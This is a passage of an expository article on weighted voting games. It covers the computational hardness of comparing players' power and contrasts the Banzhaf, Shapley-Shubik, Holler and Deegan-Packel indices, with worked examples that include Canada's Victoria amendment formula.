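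The list 4, 3, 3 gives the game [6; 4, 3, 3, 1]. The first three players can make totals of 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, but not 5, so every group of them either wins already or is at least two votes short. The player with one vote is therefore a dummy. The list 5, 3, 2 gives [6; 5, 3, 2, 1]. Here the player with 5 votes is one vote short, and so are the players with 3 and 2 votes together. This gives the one-vote player two swings out of a possible eight, a Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/6. The one-vote player's weight, the quota and the total number of votes are the same in both games.

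The UPC slides use almost the same construction, without the extra player, to show that it is equally hard to tell whether a voting body can deadlock, with the yes and no sides both short of the quota.

### Is the heaviest player ahead of the runner-up?

One might hope that the difficulty affects only tiny players, whose influence hardly matters anyway. Matsui and Matsui's other recipe rules this out. It puts two large players, with M + 1 and M votes, in front of the same list and uses a simple majority:

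$$\left[\tfrac{3M}{2}+1;\; M+1,\, M,\, a_1, \dots, a_k\right]$$

A coalition that separates the two large players must have at least 3M/2 + 1 − (M + 1) = M/2 votes and at most 3M/2 + 1 − M − 1 = M/2. It must therefore have exactly M/2 votes, which again makes it one half of an even split.

If the three small players have 4, 3 and 3 votes, the game is [16; 11, 10, 4, 3, 3]. No group of them has exactly 5 votes, so players 1 and 2 are equally influential. If they have 5, 3 and 2 votes, the game is [16; 11, 10, 5, 3, 2]. Either the player with 5 votes or the players with 3 and 2 can join player 1 to reach the quota of 16, but would have only 15 with player 2. Player 1 is therefore strictly more influential, with ten swings to player 2's six.

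| Game | Groups of the list players with 5 votes | Result | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [6; 4, 3, 3, 1] | none | last player is a dummy | 0 | 0 |
| [6; 5, 3, 2, 1] | {5}, {3, 2} | last player has influence | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| [16; 11, 10, 4, 3, 3] | none | players 1 and 2 tie | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| [16; 11, 10, 5, 3, 2] | {5}, {3, 2} | player 1 leads player 2 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.4 and 0.233 |

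The difference between the two large players' indices in the last row equals the index of the one-vote player in the second row, 1/4 for Banzhaf and 1/6 for Shapley-Shubik. The two quantities are equal for every list. Each group of list players with total M/2 gives the one-vote player one swing out of 2ᵏ and adds the same 1/2ᵏ to the difference between the large players. Calculating either quantity exactly therefore means counting the solutions to a partition problem, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

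### What the theorems establish

Matsui and Matsui complete the proofs by showing that both questions belong to NP, since a swing or a separating coalition is short evidence for a "yes". They state four theorems, one for each question and index. It is NP-complete to decide whether a player has any power, and also whether player 1 is strictly stronger than player 2, under both the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices. The choice of index makes no difference, because both are zero exactly for dummies and equal for two players exactly when they are equally influential.

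The result about dummies was already partly known. In their later survey, Matsui and Matsui note that Garey and Johnson's book lists it without proof. Prasad and Kelly (1990) had proved in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* that deciding whether a power index is nonzero is NP-complete.

Matsui and Matsui conclude from the theorem about the two heaviest players that calculating only the values of at least 1/n, where n is the number of players, is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The players' Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 1, as do their normalised Banzhaf indices, so the heaviest player has at least 1/n. Suppose a fast method could calculate every value of at least 1/n. If player 2 were missing from the results, player 1 would be ahead, and if both were there, we could compare them. The method would therefore settle whether player 1 leads,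 which is the question in the theorem.

Switching to another index doesn't necessarily help. Yasuko Matsui's *Complexity Results for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* shows that an index is NP-hard to calculate if only dummies get zero, or if only equally influential players get equal values. The Deegan-Packel index meets the first condition, so it is NP-hard to calculate. It doesn't meet the second, so equal values do not prove a tie. In the game [26; 20, 6, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] from the survey, it gives the players with 6 and 2 votes the same value, 1/14, even though the player with 20 votes wins with the 6-vote player and loses with the 2-vote player.

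### Proving a lead and proving a tie

If player 1 is ahead, one separating coalition proves it, and anyone can check that coalition with two additions, however long it took to find. A tie means that no coalition of the other players separates the two, so a single coalition cannot prove it. No known method always gives a comparably short proof of a tie.

The question "are these two players tied?" belongs to coNP, the class of yes/no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. If every tie also had a short proof, then every list of numbers that cannot be split evenly would have a short proof of that fact, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ.

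Particular ties can still have short proofs, as the one between Labour and the Liberal Democrats in 2010 does. The Matsui and Matsui survey gives a more general test for a tie between the heaviest and the lightest player. If these two are equally influential, so is everyone between them, and only the number of players in a coalition matters. That happens exactly when, for some k, the k lightest players together reach the quota and the k − 1 heaviest do not:

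$$w_{n-k+1} + \cdots + w_n \;\ge\; q \;>\; w_1 + \cdots + w_{k-1}$$

The game [9; 8, 7, 2] passes with k = 2, since the two lightest players together have 9 votes, which meets the quota, and the heaviest has only 8. If the weights are sorted, the test takes a number of steps proportional to n. So it is easy to tell whether the heaviest player has more influence than the lightest, but it can be hard to tell whether it has more than the second heaviest.

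The survey also gives a test for dummies that requires fewer checks. If a player is a dummy, every lighter player is too. Let αⱼ be the largest losing total that the players heavier than j can make. Then j is a dummy exactly when αⱼ plus the votes of j and all the lighter players is below the quota. In [16; 10, 10, 10, 1], the largest such total for the last player is 10, and adding that player's vote gives only 11, so the last player is a dummy. In [21; 10, 10, 10, 10, 1], it is 20, and one more vote reaches the quota, so the last player is not a dummy. Finding αⱼ is a hard problem of the same kind as partition, although it is fast when the quota is a small number.

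### Checks that stay easy

Before searching for a separating coalition, it is worth trying the comparisons that the weights settle with a few additions. Two players with equal weights are always tied. Aziz lists three other kinds of player that are easy to recognise:

- A player has a veto if the others' votes add up to less than the quota. Someone with a veto is strictly ahead of everyone without one, because the group of all the other players separates them. Two players with vetoes are tied.
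- A player wins alone if their weight is at least the quota. Such a player is strictly ahead of anyone who cannot win alone, since the empty coalition separates them. Two players who can both win alone are tied.
- A dictator wins alone and has a veto. Everybody else is then a dummy, so all the others are tied with one another.

These checks test the smallest and largest possible separating coalitions. Single players are a natural next choice. If none of these works, the question remains open.

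There is also a quick test that can show a player is not a dummy, whatever the quota. Zuckerman and colleagues list the other players from lightest to heaviest. A player with weight w is never a dummy if each of the others weighs no more than w plus the total weight of those before it in the list. In the five-player game, C has 15 votes. The others have 15, 15, 20 and 35 votes, and the limits are 15, 30, 45 and 65, so no quota can make C a dummy.

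If the test fails, some quota makes the player a dummy, but it may not be the quota in use. In [6; 5, 3, 2, 1], the player with one vote fails at the first step, because the next lightest player has 2 votes. This player would be a dummy with a quota of 2, because each of the others would win alone, but has two swings with the actual quota of 6. The test therefore makes it easy to decide whether *some* quota makes a player a dummy, but deciding this for a *given* quota is hard.

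### How often the difficult cases arise

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the partition problem is hard only when the numbers are very large compared with how many there are. In practice, this means they have about as many binary digits as the list has entries. When the numbers are small, a program can keep track of the possible totals instead of every possible group, as it can in voting games with small weights.

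Mertens reviews how, for random numbers of this kind, the chance of an even split jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow band as the list gets longer and the size of the numbers stays fixed. For random numbers with 20 binary digits, which go up to about a million, the jump comes at about 22 numbers, and the search also takes longest there. With longer lists, the search gets faster because even splits become so common that a program soon finds one. In Mertens's experiments with more than 80 numbers, the program that starts with the differencing method found a perfect split on its first attempt.

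We can apply this to Matsui and Matsui's games with two large players, whose weights differ by one vote. Suppose the small players' weights are random numbers up to a million. By Mertens's formula, with 15 small players the chance that the extra vote matters is less than 1%. With 40, we expect roughly 230,000 coalitions of small players that would win with the heavier large player but lose with the lighter one. If the large players' weights differed by more than one vote, more coalition totals would fall in the range where only the heavier player can bring a win, so the difference would be even more likely to matter.

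Real voting bodies are not random lists, so these figures are only a rough guide to where to expect ties. Twenty parties that share 650 seats can form over a million coalitions but only 651 different totals, so a party with more seats probably has more influence if the seats are spread fairly evenly. The 2010 tie arose because three parties held nearly all the seats, which leaves few enough relevant coalitions to check by hand. The difficult cases are those where the number of players roughly matches the number of binary digits in their weights. For holdings of up to a billion shares, that means about 32 shareholders, who can form some four billion coalitions, and a computer can search that many. If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a fast method that works for every game, but they don't imply that a typical parliament or shareholders' meeting is hard to analyse.

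### How the description of the game changes the difficulty

All of this assumes the game is given as a quota and a list of weights. Aziz compares four ways to describe a game. One can list every winning coalition, list only the minimal winning coalitions, give a quota and one weight per player, or give several sets of quota and weights and require a winning coalition to meet every quota.

| Task | All winning coalitions | Minimal winning coalitions | One list of weights | Several lists of weights |
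|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the dummies | fast | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Order the players, without identifying ties | fast | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Order the players and identify ties | fast | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard questions become easy to answer with a list of minimal winning coalitions. For [6; 4, 3, 3, 1], the list consists of the three pairs formed from the first three players, so the last player is a dummy. For [6; 5, 3, 2, 1], it consists of the player with 5 votes paired with each of the others, and the other three players together, so nobody is a dummy. For [16; 11, 10, 5, 3, 2], it includes two pairs with player 1 and only one with player 2, which puts player 1 ahead by the counting rule of Winder and Aziz.

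When a game is given as a list of coalitions, the check is fast only relative to the length of that list, which can be enormous, as it is for the Electoral College. Anyone who starts with the weights has to produce the list first, and this can take more work than searching directly for a separating coalition.

With several lists of weights, even the order without ties becomes hard, because there may not be one. Aziz proves this with another reduction from the partition problem. For the list 5, 3, 2, the thesis version combines these two rules:

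$$[510;\; 500, 300, 200, 10, 9, 1, 0] \quad\text{and}\quad [510;\; 500, 300, 200, 9, 10, 0, 1]$$

The last four players have the weights from Aziz's four-player example of a game that is not complete. The player with 500 votes needs 10 more votes in each list, so the last four can decide the result as they do in that example. Players 4 and 5 are therefore incomparable, and the players cannot all be ranked by influence.

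If we use 4, 3, 3 instead, the large players have 400, 300 and 300 votes, and no combination of them has a total strictly between 400 and 600. The last four players have only 20 votes among them in either list, too few to make up the difference, so they are all dummies. The three large players have the same weights in both lists, so all the players are comparable. An algorithm that could always produce the order, or report that there is none, would again solve the partition problem.

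Comparing players can be just as hard when a game is described without weights. In an influence game, the players belong to a social network, and a team wins if its influence spreads to enough members. *Social Influence as a Voting System* (2012) proves that deciding whether a player in such a game is a dummy, or whether two players are interchangeable, is coNP-complete, even when all the connections in the network have the same strength.

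## Choosing between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

Once a separating coalition shows that one player is more influential than another, we usually want to know by how much. In a weighted voting game, as in any complete game, the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices always rank the players in the same order, but the gaps between players can differ widely from one index to the other.

### One large player and fourteen small ones

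Suppose one player has 7 votes, fourteen others have 1 vote each, and a proposal needs 11 of the 21 votes to pass. The large player has a third of the votes.

The large player has a swing when the coalition contains between 4 and 10 small players. With fewer than 4, its 7 votes are not enough, and 11 or more small players win without them. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions of small players, 15,444 fall in this range, so the large player's absolute Banzhaf index is 0.943. A small player has a swing when the others in the coalition hold exactly 10 votes. These others are either the large player and 3 of the other 13 small players, or 10 of those 13. There are 286 coalitions of each kind, so a small player has 572 swings and an index of 0.035.

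For the Shapley-Shubik index, whether the large player is pivotal depends only on how many small players join before it. In a random order, every number from 0 to 14 is equally likely, and the large player is pivotal for seven of these fifteen numbers, so its index is 7/15. The small players share the other 8/15 equally, or about 0.038 each.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf, absolute | Banzhaf, normalised |
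|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large player | 7 | 33% | 0.467 | 0.943 | 0.659 |
| Each small player | 1 | 4.8% | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Ratio | 7 | 7 | 12.25 | 27 | 27 |

The large player is about 12 times as strong as a small one under one index and 27 times as strong under the other. A small player's Shapley-Shubik and absolute Banzhaf values are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the large player's values.

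### Two assumptions about the other voters

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, traced the difference between the indices to two assumptions about how people vote. Under both, each player votes yes with some probability p, and a player's index is the probability that their vote decides the result.

Under the independence assumption, each player has a separate probability p of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the draws are independent and average one half, this is equivalent to every player tossing a fair coin, and a player's probability of deciding the result is its Banzhaf index. Under the homogeneity assumption, all players share a single p, drawn afresh for each proposal, and a player's probability of deciding the result is its Shapley-Shubik index. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) describes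 the common p as a proposal's level of acceptability, which is close to 1 for a proposal that attracts everybody, close to 0 for an unreasonable one, and around one half for a controversial one.

The proof takes one step. For a given p, the yes-voters among the other players are exactly the s members of a coalition T with probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. If p is always one half, this equals 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the weight of each swing in the Banzhaf index. Averaging over all values of p instead gives

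$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-1-s}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight of a swing of size s in the Shapley-Shubik index.

In the game with fifteen players, the two assumptions lead to very different numbers of yes votes among the small players.

| Small players voting yes | Effect of the large player's vote | Probability with fair coins | Probability with a common p |
|---|---|---|---|
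| 0 to 3 | none, the proposal fails | 2.9% | 26.7% |
| 4 to 10 | decides the result | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| 11 to 14 | none, the proposal passes | 2.9% | 26.7% |

The Banzhaf index treats the fourteen small players' votes as independent fair coin tosses, which rarely produce a lopsided result, so the large player nearly always decides the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that all players vote yes with the same probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every number of yes votes from 0 to 14 is then equally likely, and many proposals are so popular or unpopular that the large player cannot change the outcome. The large player decides the outcome about 30% of the time when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 4% of the time when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

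The gap widens as the number of small players grows. Suppose the large player keeps a third of the votes, more and more small players share the rest, and a proposal needs a simple majority. With fair coins, the small players split ever closer to half and half, so the large player's Banzhaf index approaches 1. With a common p, the large player decides whenever roughly a quarter to three quarters of the small players vote yes, so the Shapley-Shubik index approaches 1/2. Dubey and Shapley pointed out striking differences between the indices in games with many small voters in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*.

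The Shapley-Shubik index sometimes gives stronger players a larger lead than the Banzhaf index does. In the United Nations Security Council, a permanent member has 848 swings and an elected member has 84, so the Banzhaf ratio is about 10, while the Shapley-Shubik ratio is about 105. A permanent member can decide the result only if the other four all vote yes. The probability of this is 1/16 if each member independently votes yes with probability 1/2, as the Banzhaf index assumes, but 1/5 if all members share a yes probability p drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, as the Shapley-Shubik index assumes. An elected member can decide the result only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. This is very unlikely with a common p, because a proposal popular enough to win over all five permanent members usually has the support of more than three elected members.

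*The Power of the Largest Player* (Kurz, 2018) gives a smaller example, in which four property owners hold 50%, 26%, 15% and 9% of the shares and decide by a two-thirds majority. The normalised Banzhaf index gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives them 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The largest owner, who has a veto, scores 1.67 times as high as the second largest on the Banzhaf index and 2.33 times as high on the Shapley-Shubik index.

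### Semivalues

Both indices belong to a family of power indices known as semivalues, which add up a player's swings with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. Freixas gives the general formula:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_t\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big], \qquad t = |T|$$

The weights p₀ to pₙ₋₁ cannot be negative, and they must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{k}\, p_k = 1$$

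The second condition makes the index a probability. If we choose a size at random, and then a random coalition of that size from the other players, each term of the sum is the probability of choosing size k, and ψ is the probability that the coalition is a swing for player i.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same total weight to each of the n possible sizes of the coalition a player joins, whereas the Banzhaf index is the only semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight. Most coalitions contain about half the players, so the Banzhaf index puts most of its weight on coalitions of about that size.

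This explains why the small players' values hardly differ in the game with fifteen players. All their swings have either 4 or 10 other members, and each counts for 1/15,015 in the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/16,384 in the Banzhaf index. Most of the large player's swings have close to 7, and a swing with exactly 7 counts for only 1/51,480 in the Shapley-Shubik index, less than a third of its weight in the Banzhaf index. A player whose swings mostly involve very small or very large coalitions, such as one with a veto, does better on the Shapley-Shubik index.

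The formula for the difference between two players carries over to every semivalue. Each separating coalition with t members adds pₜ + pₜ₊₁ to the difference. Freixas calls a semivalue regular if every pₜ is positive, and a regular semivalue always gives the more influential player the higher value. In a complete game, the infinitely many regular semivalues therefore all rank the players in the same order, but they can differ in the size of the gaps between players.

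A semivalue with some weights equal to zero can give two players the same value when one is strictly more influential, though it never ranks the less influential player higher. In the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], A and B each have one swing in which they join a single other player. A semivalue that counts only swings of this kind gives both of them 1/4, even though A is more influential. One that counts only swings in which a player joins three others gives B and C the same value, even though B is more influential.

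### Influence or a share of a prize

Straffin's models concern how people vote, but there is also a longer-running dispute about what "power" means. In *A priori voting power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) distinguish two notions of power, which they believe need different measures. Machover calls them I-power and P-power in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*.

I-power is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. Voters judge each proposal on its merits, and the result affects everyone, however they voted. No bargaining is needed, so I-power makes sense even with a secret ballot. P-power is the share a voter can expect of a prize that only the winners receive, such as the posts in a coalition government. It assumes bargaining, binding agreements and open voting, because the winners must know who deserves a share.

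Machover holds that the absolute Banzhaf index measures influence and that the Shapley-Shubik index is an attempt to measure expected shares. In one of Machover's examples, a committee has seven members with one vote each. Each member's share of the total and Shapley-Shubik index are 1/7 under both unanimity and simple majority, but a member decides the result with probability 1/64 under unanimity and 20/64 under simple majority. Influence therefore has an absolute level that depends on the rule, but a share does not, because the rule doesn't set the size of the prize. Machover also points out that Rae, Coleman and Barry, like Penrose and Banzhaf before them, set out to measure influence and independently arrived at essentially the same formula.

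Machover also criticizes the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of shares. No convincing bargaining model exists for yes/no games with more than two players, so the index's justification rests on the general axioms behind the Shapley value, which Machover considers vulnerable. Machover accepts that Straffin's common p makes the index a measure of influence, but one that assumes voters behave like clones rather than starting from ignorance about them.

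Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz reply in *I-Power and P-Power* that each index has both kinds of justification. In the original interpretation of the Shapley-Shubik index, members join in order of enthusiasm and the index is a player's probability of being pivotal, which involves no prize. The Banzhaf index can also serve as a rule for dividing a prize, because it averages a player's contributions to coalitions as the Shapley value does, but with different weights, so they argue that if either index expresses a share, both do.

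*A probabilistic unified approach for power indices in simple games* (Freixas and Pons, 2019) interprets the normalised Banzhaf index as a player's expected share of a prize. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member. The critical members split the prize equally, and the chance that a coalition forms is proportional to how many critical members it has. A coalition with three critical members is three times as likely to form as one with a single critical member, but gives each of them a third as much, so every swing adds the same amount to a player's expected share. In the five-player game, A's expected share is therefore 11/25. However, it is hard to see why a coalition should be more likely to form because more of its members could make it lose by leaving.

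The axioms do not decide between the indices either, since *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001) derives both from nearly identical lists of axioms. The reply therefore refutes the claim that either formula inherently belongs to one notion of power. The indices are still not interchangeable, because each interpretation brings its own assumptions, which may fit a given voting body well or badly.

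### Which question each index answers

When nothing is known about the proposals or the other voters, the absolute Banzhaf index measures how often the result would change if a player voted the other way. It is the natural choice for judging a constitution before anyone knows who will hold which seat.

If votes tend to move together, the Shapley-Shubik index gives a better answer to the same question. Petróczy and Csató choose it for the Council of the European Union because they consider the member states' preferences similar rather than independent, so support from some countries makes support from others more likely. It is still a strong assumption that all voters share the same probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, since this makes near-unanimous proposals as common as divisive ones. A body that votes mostly on contested proposals would be closer to the Banzhaf assumption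 that each member independently votes yes with probability 1/2.

The Shapley-Shubik index also has a slightly different interpretation, which doesn't require any link between the votes. Suppose the players vote one after another in a random order, until one player's vote settles the result and the remaining votes can no longer change it. *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (2016) includes the result that a player's chance of casting this vote equals the Shapley-Shubik index, even if everyone votes independently and whatever the probability of a yes. Exactly one player settles the result each time, whereas the number of players who could have changed it varies. In the game with fifteen players, if the large player and four small ones vote yes, any of the five could have defeated the proposal by voting no. If all fifteen vote yes, no single player could have defeated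 it.

The choice of index matters when designing a voting body whose members represent constituencies of different sizes. If every citizen votes by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one citizen decides the constituency's vote is inversely proportional to the square root of its population. Citizens then have equal influence if the delegates' Banzhaf indices are proportional to the square roots of the populations, which Napel describes as Penrose's square root rule. Petróczy and Csató rely instead on a model by Kurz and others in which the assembly picks a point on a line, such as a level of spending. Each delegate takes the position of the constituency's median voter, and opinions within a constituency are correlated. A delegate's chance of being decisive then approaches the Shapley-Shubik index as the assembly grows, and fairness requires Shapley-Shubik indices proportional to population.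 A country with nine times the population of another should have three times the power by the first standard and nine times by the second.

The Shapley-Shubik index is the more usual choice for the division of a fixed prize, but without a convincing bargaining model it is a benchmark, not a forecast of what the parties will get. Napel regards most debates about which index is "better" as futile, and borrows the game theorist Robert Aumann's comparison of different concepts to road maps and geological maps of the same area. This view is sound as long as each figure is reported with its assumptions. "The large player has 47% of the power" and "the large player has 66% of the power" sound like rival claims about one fact. It is clearer to say that the large player decides 47% of votes if proposals vary evenly in popularity, and 94% if everyone else tosses a coin. These two facts are compatible,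 and anyone who knows the voting body can judge which assumption is closer.

### Indices that can rank a lighter player higher

The Holler and Deegan-Packel indices, which count only minimal winning coalitions, can assign more power to a lighter player than to a heavier one. Deegan and Packel assume that only these coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that the members split a prize equally. Holler instead assumes that a coalition produces a public good, which each member enjoys in full, so his index is also called the public good index.

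In the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the two indices compare with the Banzhaf index as follows.

| Player | Votes | Minimal winning coalitions | Holler | Deegan-Packel | Banzhaf, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 4 | 4/15 = 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.44 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 2/15 = 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.20 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | 3 | 3/15 = 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.12 |

Both indices rank B last, although B has more votes than C, D or E. Three of B's five swings are in the coalitions ABC, ABD and ABE, which are not minimal because A and B can win without the third member. Neither index counts these swings. All three of C's swings are in minimal coalitions, so they all count.

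Freixas and Pons give another example, which can be written [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. The Holler index gives the players with 5 and 3 votes 3/11 each, and the player with 4 votes only 2/11. The normalised Banzhaf values are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, from the largest weight to the smallest.

The indices also understate the power of very large players. In the game with fifteen players, the Holler index gives 1/9 to the large player, who has a third of the votes. Kurz proves that neither index ever gives more than 1/2 to a player who is not a dictator, whereas the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik values of such a player can be arbitrarily close to 1. If the large player had 14 votes and the quota were 14, the large player could win alone, while the small players could win without the large one only if all fourteen agreed. The Shapley-Shubik index would then give the large player 14/15, but the Holler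 index would give every player 1/15.

Felsenthal and Machover call such indices "pathological", since a heavier player can contribute at least as much as a lighter one. Machover also disputes the rationale for Holler's index. If a good is public and sharing it takes nothing away from the members of a coalition, they have no reason to exclude someone they don't need. They do have a reason if they are dividing a fixed prize, because fewer members means larger shares, but such a prize is not a public good.

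Holler (2011) answers in *Pathology or Revelation?* that researchers developed power indices because votes are a poor guide to power, so it is odd to reject an index for failing to follow votes. This answer does not address the replacement test, which does not use votes. An index that ranks C above B conflicts with the list of winning coalitions, whatever weights represent it. Holler and Napel (2004) acknowledge in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures* that the two indices violate this test as well.

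Holler's more substantial defence is that a heavier partner may be less welcome. In Holler's example, the game [51; 45, 20, 20, 15], the two players with 20 votes can win by adding either the player with 45 votes or the one with 15. All three members are critical if the lighter player joins, but neither of the original two is if the heavier one does. Players who want to be critical would therefore invite the lighter one. This is a plausible account of how parties choose partners, but it concerns bargaining over who joins a coalition, not influence over a public decision. Even in this example, the Holler index does not rank the heaviest player below the others, since it gives the player with 45 votes 3/9 and each of the others 2/9.

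Holler and Napel argue that alliances, ideological ties and control of the agenda in real institutions can make power fall as votes rise, and that a measure should be able to show this. Versions of the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices that account for groups of players who have agreed to act together can also give a player with more votes less power than one with fewer. But an analyst who knows about such alliances can put them into the model, whereas leaving out every coalition with a superfluous member, in every game, does not represent any particular alliance.

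Holler also suggests treating reversals in ranking as a warning. Suppose a lake becomes polluted if person 1 pollutes it or if at least three of four other people do. If all five pollute it, the Holler index assigns person 1 only 1/13 of the responsibility and each of the others 3/13, though person 1's action was enough by itself. If one asks instead who could have kept the lake clean, which takes person 1 and any two of the others, the index assigns 1/3 to person 1 and 1/6 to each of the others. The normalised Banzhaf index gives 11/23 and 3/23 for both questions. Holler takes the reversal as a hint that asking who is responsible for the pollution may be the wrong question. It is at least as natural to see it as a defect in the Holler index, which ranks the same people in opposite orders depending on how the question is worded.

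Holler (2019) argues in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index* that critics have misclassified the index as a measure of shares, because a public good leaves nothing to share and the index concerns influence. This makes the index harder to defend, since the replacement test compares influence. Kurz is more sympathetic in *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications?* and would keep it among the reasonable indices. Kurz partly agrees that reversals may reveal something special about a game, but has not yet seen a convincing explanation of what they reveal.

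Some games do not allow reversals. Freixas and Kurz, in *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, prove that both indices respect the replacement test in complete games whose minimal winning coalitions all have the same number of members. This fits the rule of counting memberships separately for each size, because there is only one count to compare. They also found that a mixture of the Holler and Banzhaf indices must be closer to Banzhaf than to Holler if it is never to rank a lighter player above a heavier one.

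## Voting rules under which the indices rank players differently

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can rank two players in opposite orders only if the replacement test cannot rank those players. The test can always rank them when there is one quota and one list of weights, but it can fail when a proposal has to win several majorities at once, as in a legislature with two chambers or a federation whose regions must each consent. One player may then matter mainly for one majority and another player for a different one, and which one ranks higher can depend on the index.

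### Rules that need several majorities

A combined rule consists of two or more weighted voting games with the same players, and a coalition wins only if it wins in all of them. If the players' weights are in the same order in every game, the rule is complete and the indices rank the players the same way. Two players can be incomparable when one has more weight in one game and the other has more weight in another.

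The four-player game from Aziz is a small example:

[10; 10, 9, 1, 0] and [10; 9, 10, 0, 1]

Players 1 and 2 are incomparable because, unless they join each other, player 1 wins only with player 4 and player 2 only with player 3. Players 3 and 4 are incomparable for the same reason.

The two indices still rank the players the same way in this game. Players 1 and 2 each have two swings with one other member and two with two other members, while players 3 and 4 each have one of each kind. The Banzhaf index is 1/2 for players 1 and 2 and 1/4 for players 3 and 4, and the Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 and 1/6 respectively. The ties occur because exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 swaps the two lists but leaves the rule unchanged, so any index that depends only on the rule must give 1 and 2 the same value, and likewise 3 and 4. Tomiyama's result for small games means that the two indices must rank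 the players in the same order in any simple game with five or fewer players.

Two players may be comparable even if the weight lists in a combined rule rank them in opposite orders, because the conflict may never affect a result. It is NP-hard to decide whether a combined rule is complete, meaning that every two players are comparable. A rule is not complete if some coalition wins when joined by one player but loses when joined by another, while a second coalition does the reverse, but finding two such coalitions may require a long search.

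The number of lists also doesn't determine whether a game is complete. Every simple game can be written as a combined rule with enough lists, and the smallest number needed is the game's dimension. Aziz notes that the dimension can grow exponentially with the number of players, and that there are complete games of every dimension. The European Union's rule after its enlargements had three lists and was complete, while the four-player game has two and is not.

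### Canada's Victoria formula

In June 1971 the Canadian prime minister and the provincial premiers drew up a charter in Victoria that included a procedure for amending the constitution. Article 49, in the Government of Canada's *Constitutional Conference* (1971), required the consent of Parliament and of a majority of the provinces. The majority had to include every province that had ever had at least 25% of the population, at least two of the four Atlantic provinces, and at least two of the four western provinces with at least half of the western population between them.

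Only Ontario and Quebec met the 25% condition. The western condition requires either British Columbia and at least one prairie province or all three prairie provinces, because no two prairie provinces had half of the western population. Alberta and Manitoba, for example, had about 47% by the 1980 population shares. The requirement of a majority of provinces adds nothing, because any coalition that meets the other conditions has at least six of the ten.

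Straffin used this rule, leaving out Parliament, to show that the two indices can rank players differently. Merlin, Valognes and Pai (2004), in *Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions*, write it as three weighted games. In the first, Ontario and Quebec have one vote each and the quota is two. In the second, the Atlantic provinces have one vote each and the quota is two. In the third, for the west, British Columbia has two votes, the prairie provinces have one each, and the quota is three.

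| Province | Share of population, 1980 | Swings | Banzhaf, normalised | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 35.5% | 88 | 21.78% | 31.55% |
| Quebec | 26.5% | 88 | 21.78% | 31.55% |
| British Columbia | 11.3% | 66 | 16.34% | 12.50% |
| Alberta, Manitoba, Saskatchewan (each) | 9.2%, 4.2%, 4.0% | 22 | 5.45% | 4.17% |
| Atlantic provinces (each) | 0.5% to 3.5% | 24 | 5.94% | 2.98% |

The Banzhaf index gives Prince Edward Island, which has half a percent of Canada's population, slightly more power than Alberta, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index gives Alberta 40% more power than Prince Edward Island.

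An Atlantic province has a swing when the coalition includes exactly one of the other three Atlantic provinces and the west meets its condition. There are 3 choices for the other Atlantic province and 8 ways for the west to meet its condition, giving 3 × 8 = 24 swings. A prairie province has a swing when the other western members of the coalition have exactly two votes and at least two Atlantic provinces are present. The other western members can be either British Columbia alone or the other two prairie provinces, and the Atlantic condition can be met in 11 ways, giving 2 × 11 = 22 swings. Merlin and colleagues give the same totals, but their breakdown by coalition size appears to have the columns for the two groups interchanged.

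Merlin and colleagues use two coalitions to prove that Atlantic and prairie provinces are incomparable. Ontario, Quebec, New Brunswick, British Columbia and Alberta need a second Atlantic province, so they win if Prince Edward Island joins but not if Saskatchewan does. If Nova Scotia replaces Alberta, the coalition needs a prairie province instead, so it wins with Saskatchewan but not with Prince Edward Island.

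Of the 256 coalitions of the other eight provinces, 17 are separating. Eight favour the prairie province and contain Ontario, Quebec, at least two of the other three Atlantic provinces, and, from the west, only British Columbia or only the other two prairie provinces. The remaining nine favour the Atlantic province and contain Ontario, Quebec, one other Atlantic province, British Columbia, and one or both of the other prairie provinces.

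| Size of separating coalition | In favour of the prairie province | In favour of the Atlantic province | Weight of each in the Shapley-Shubik difference |
|---|---|---|---|
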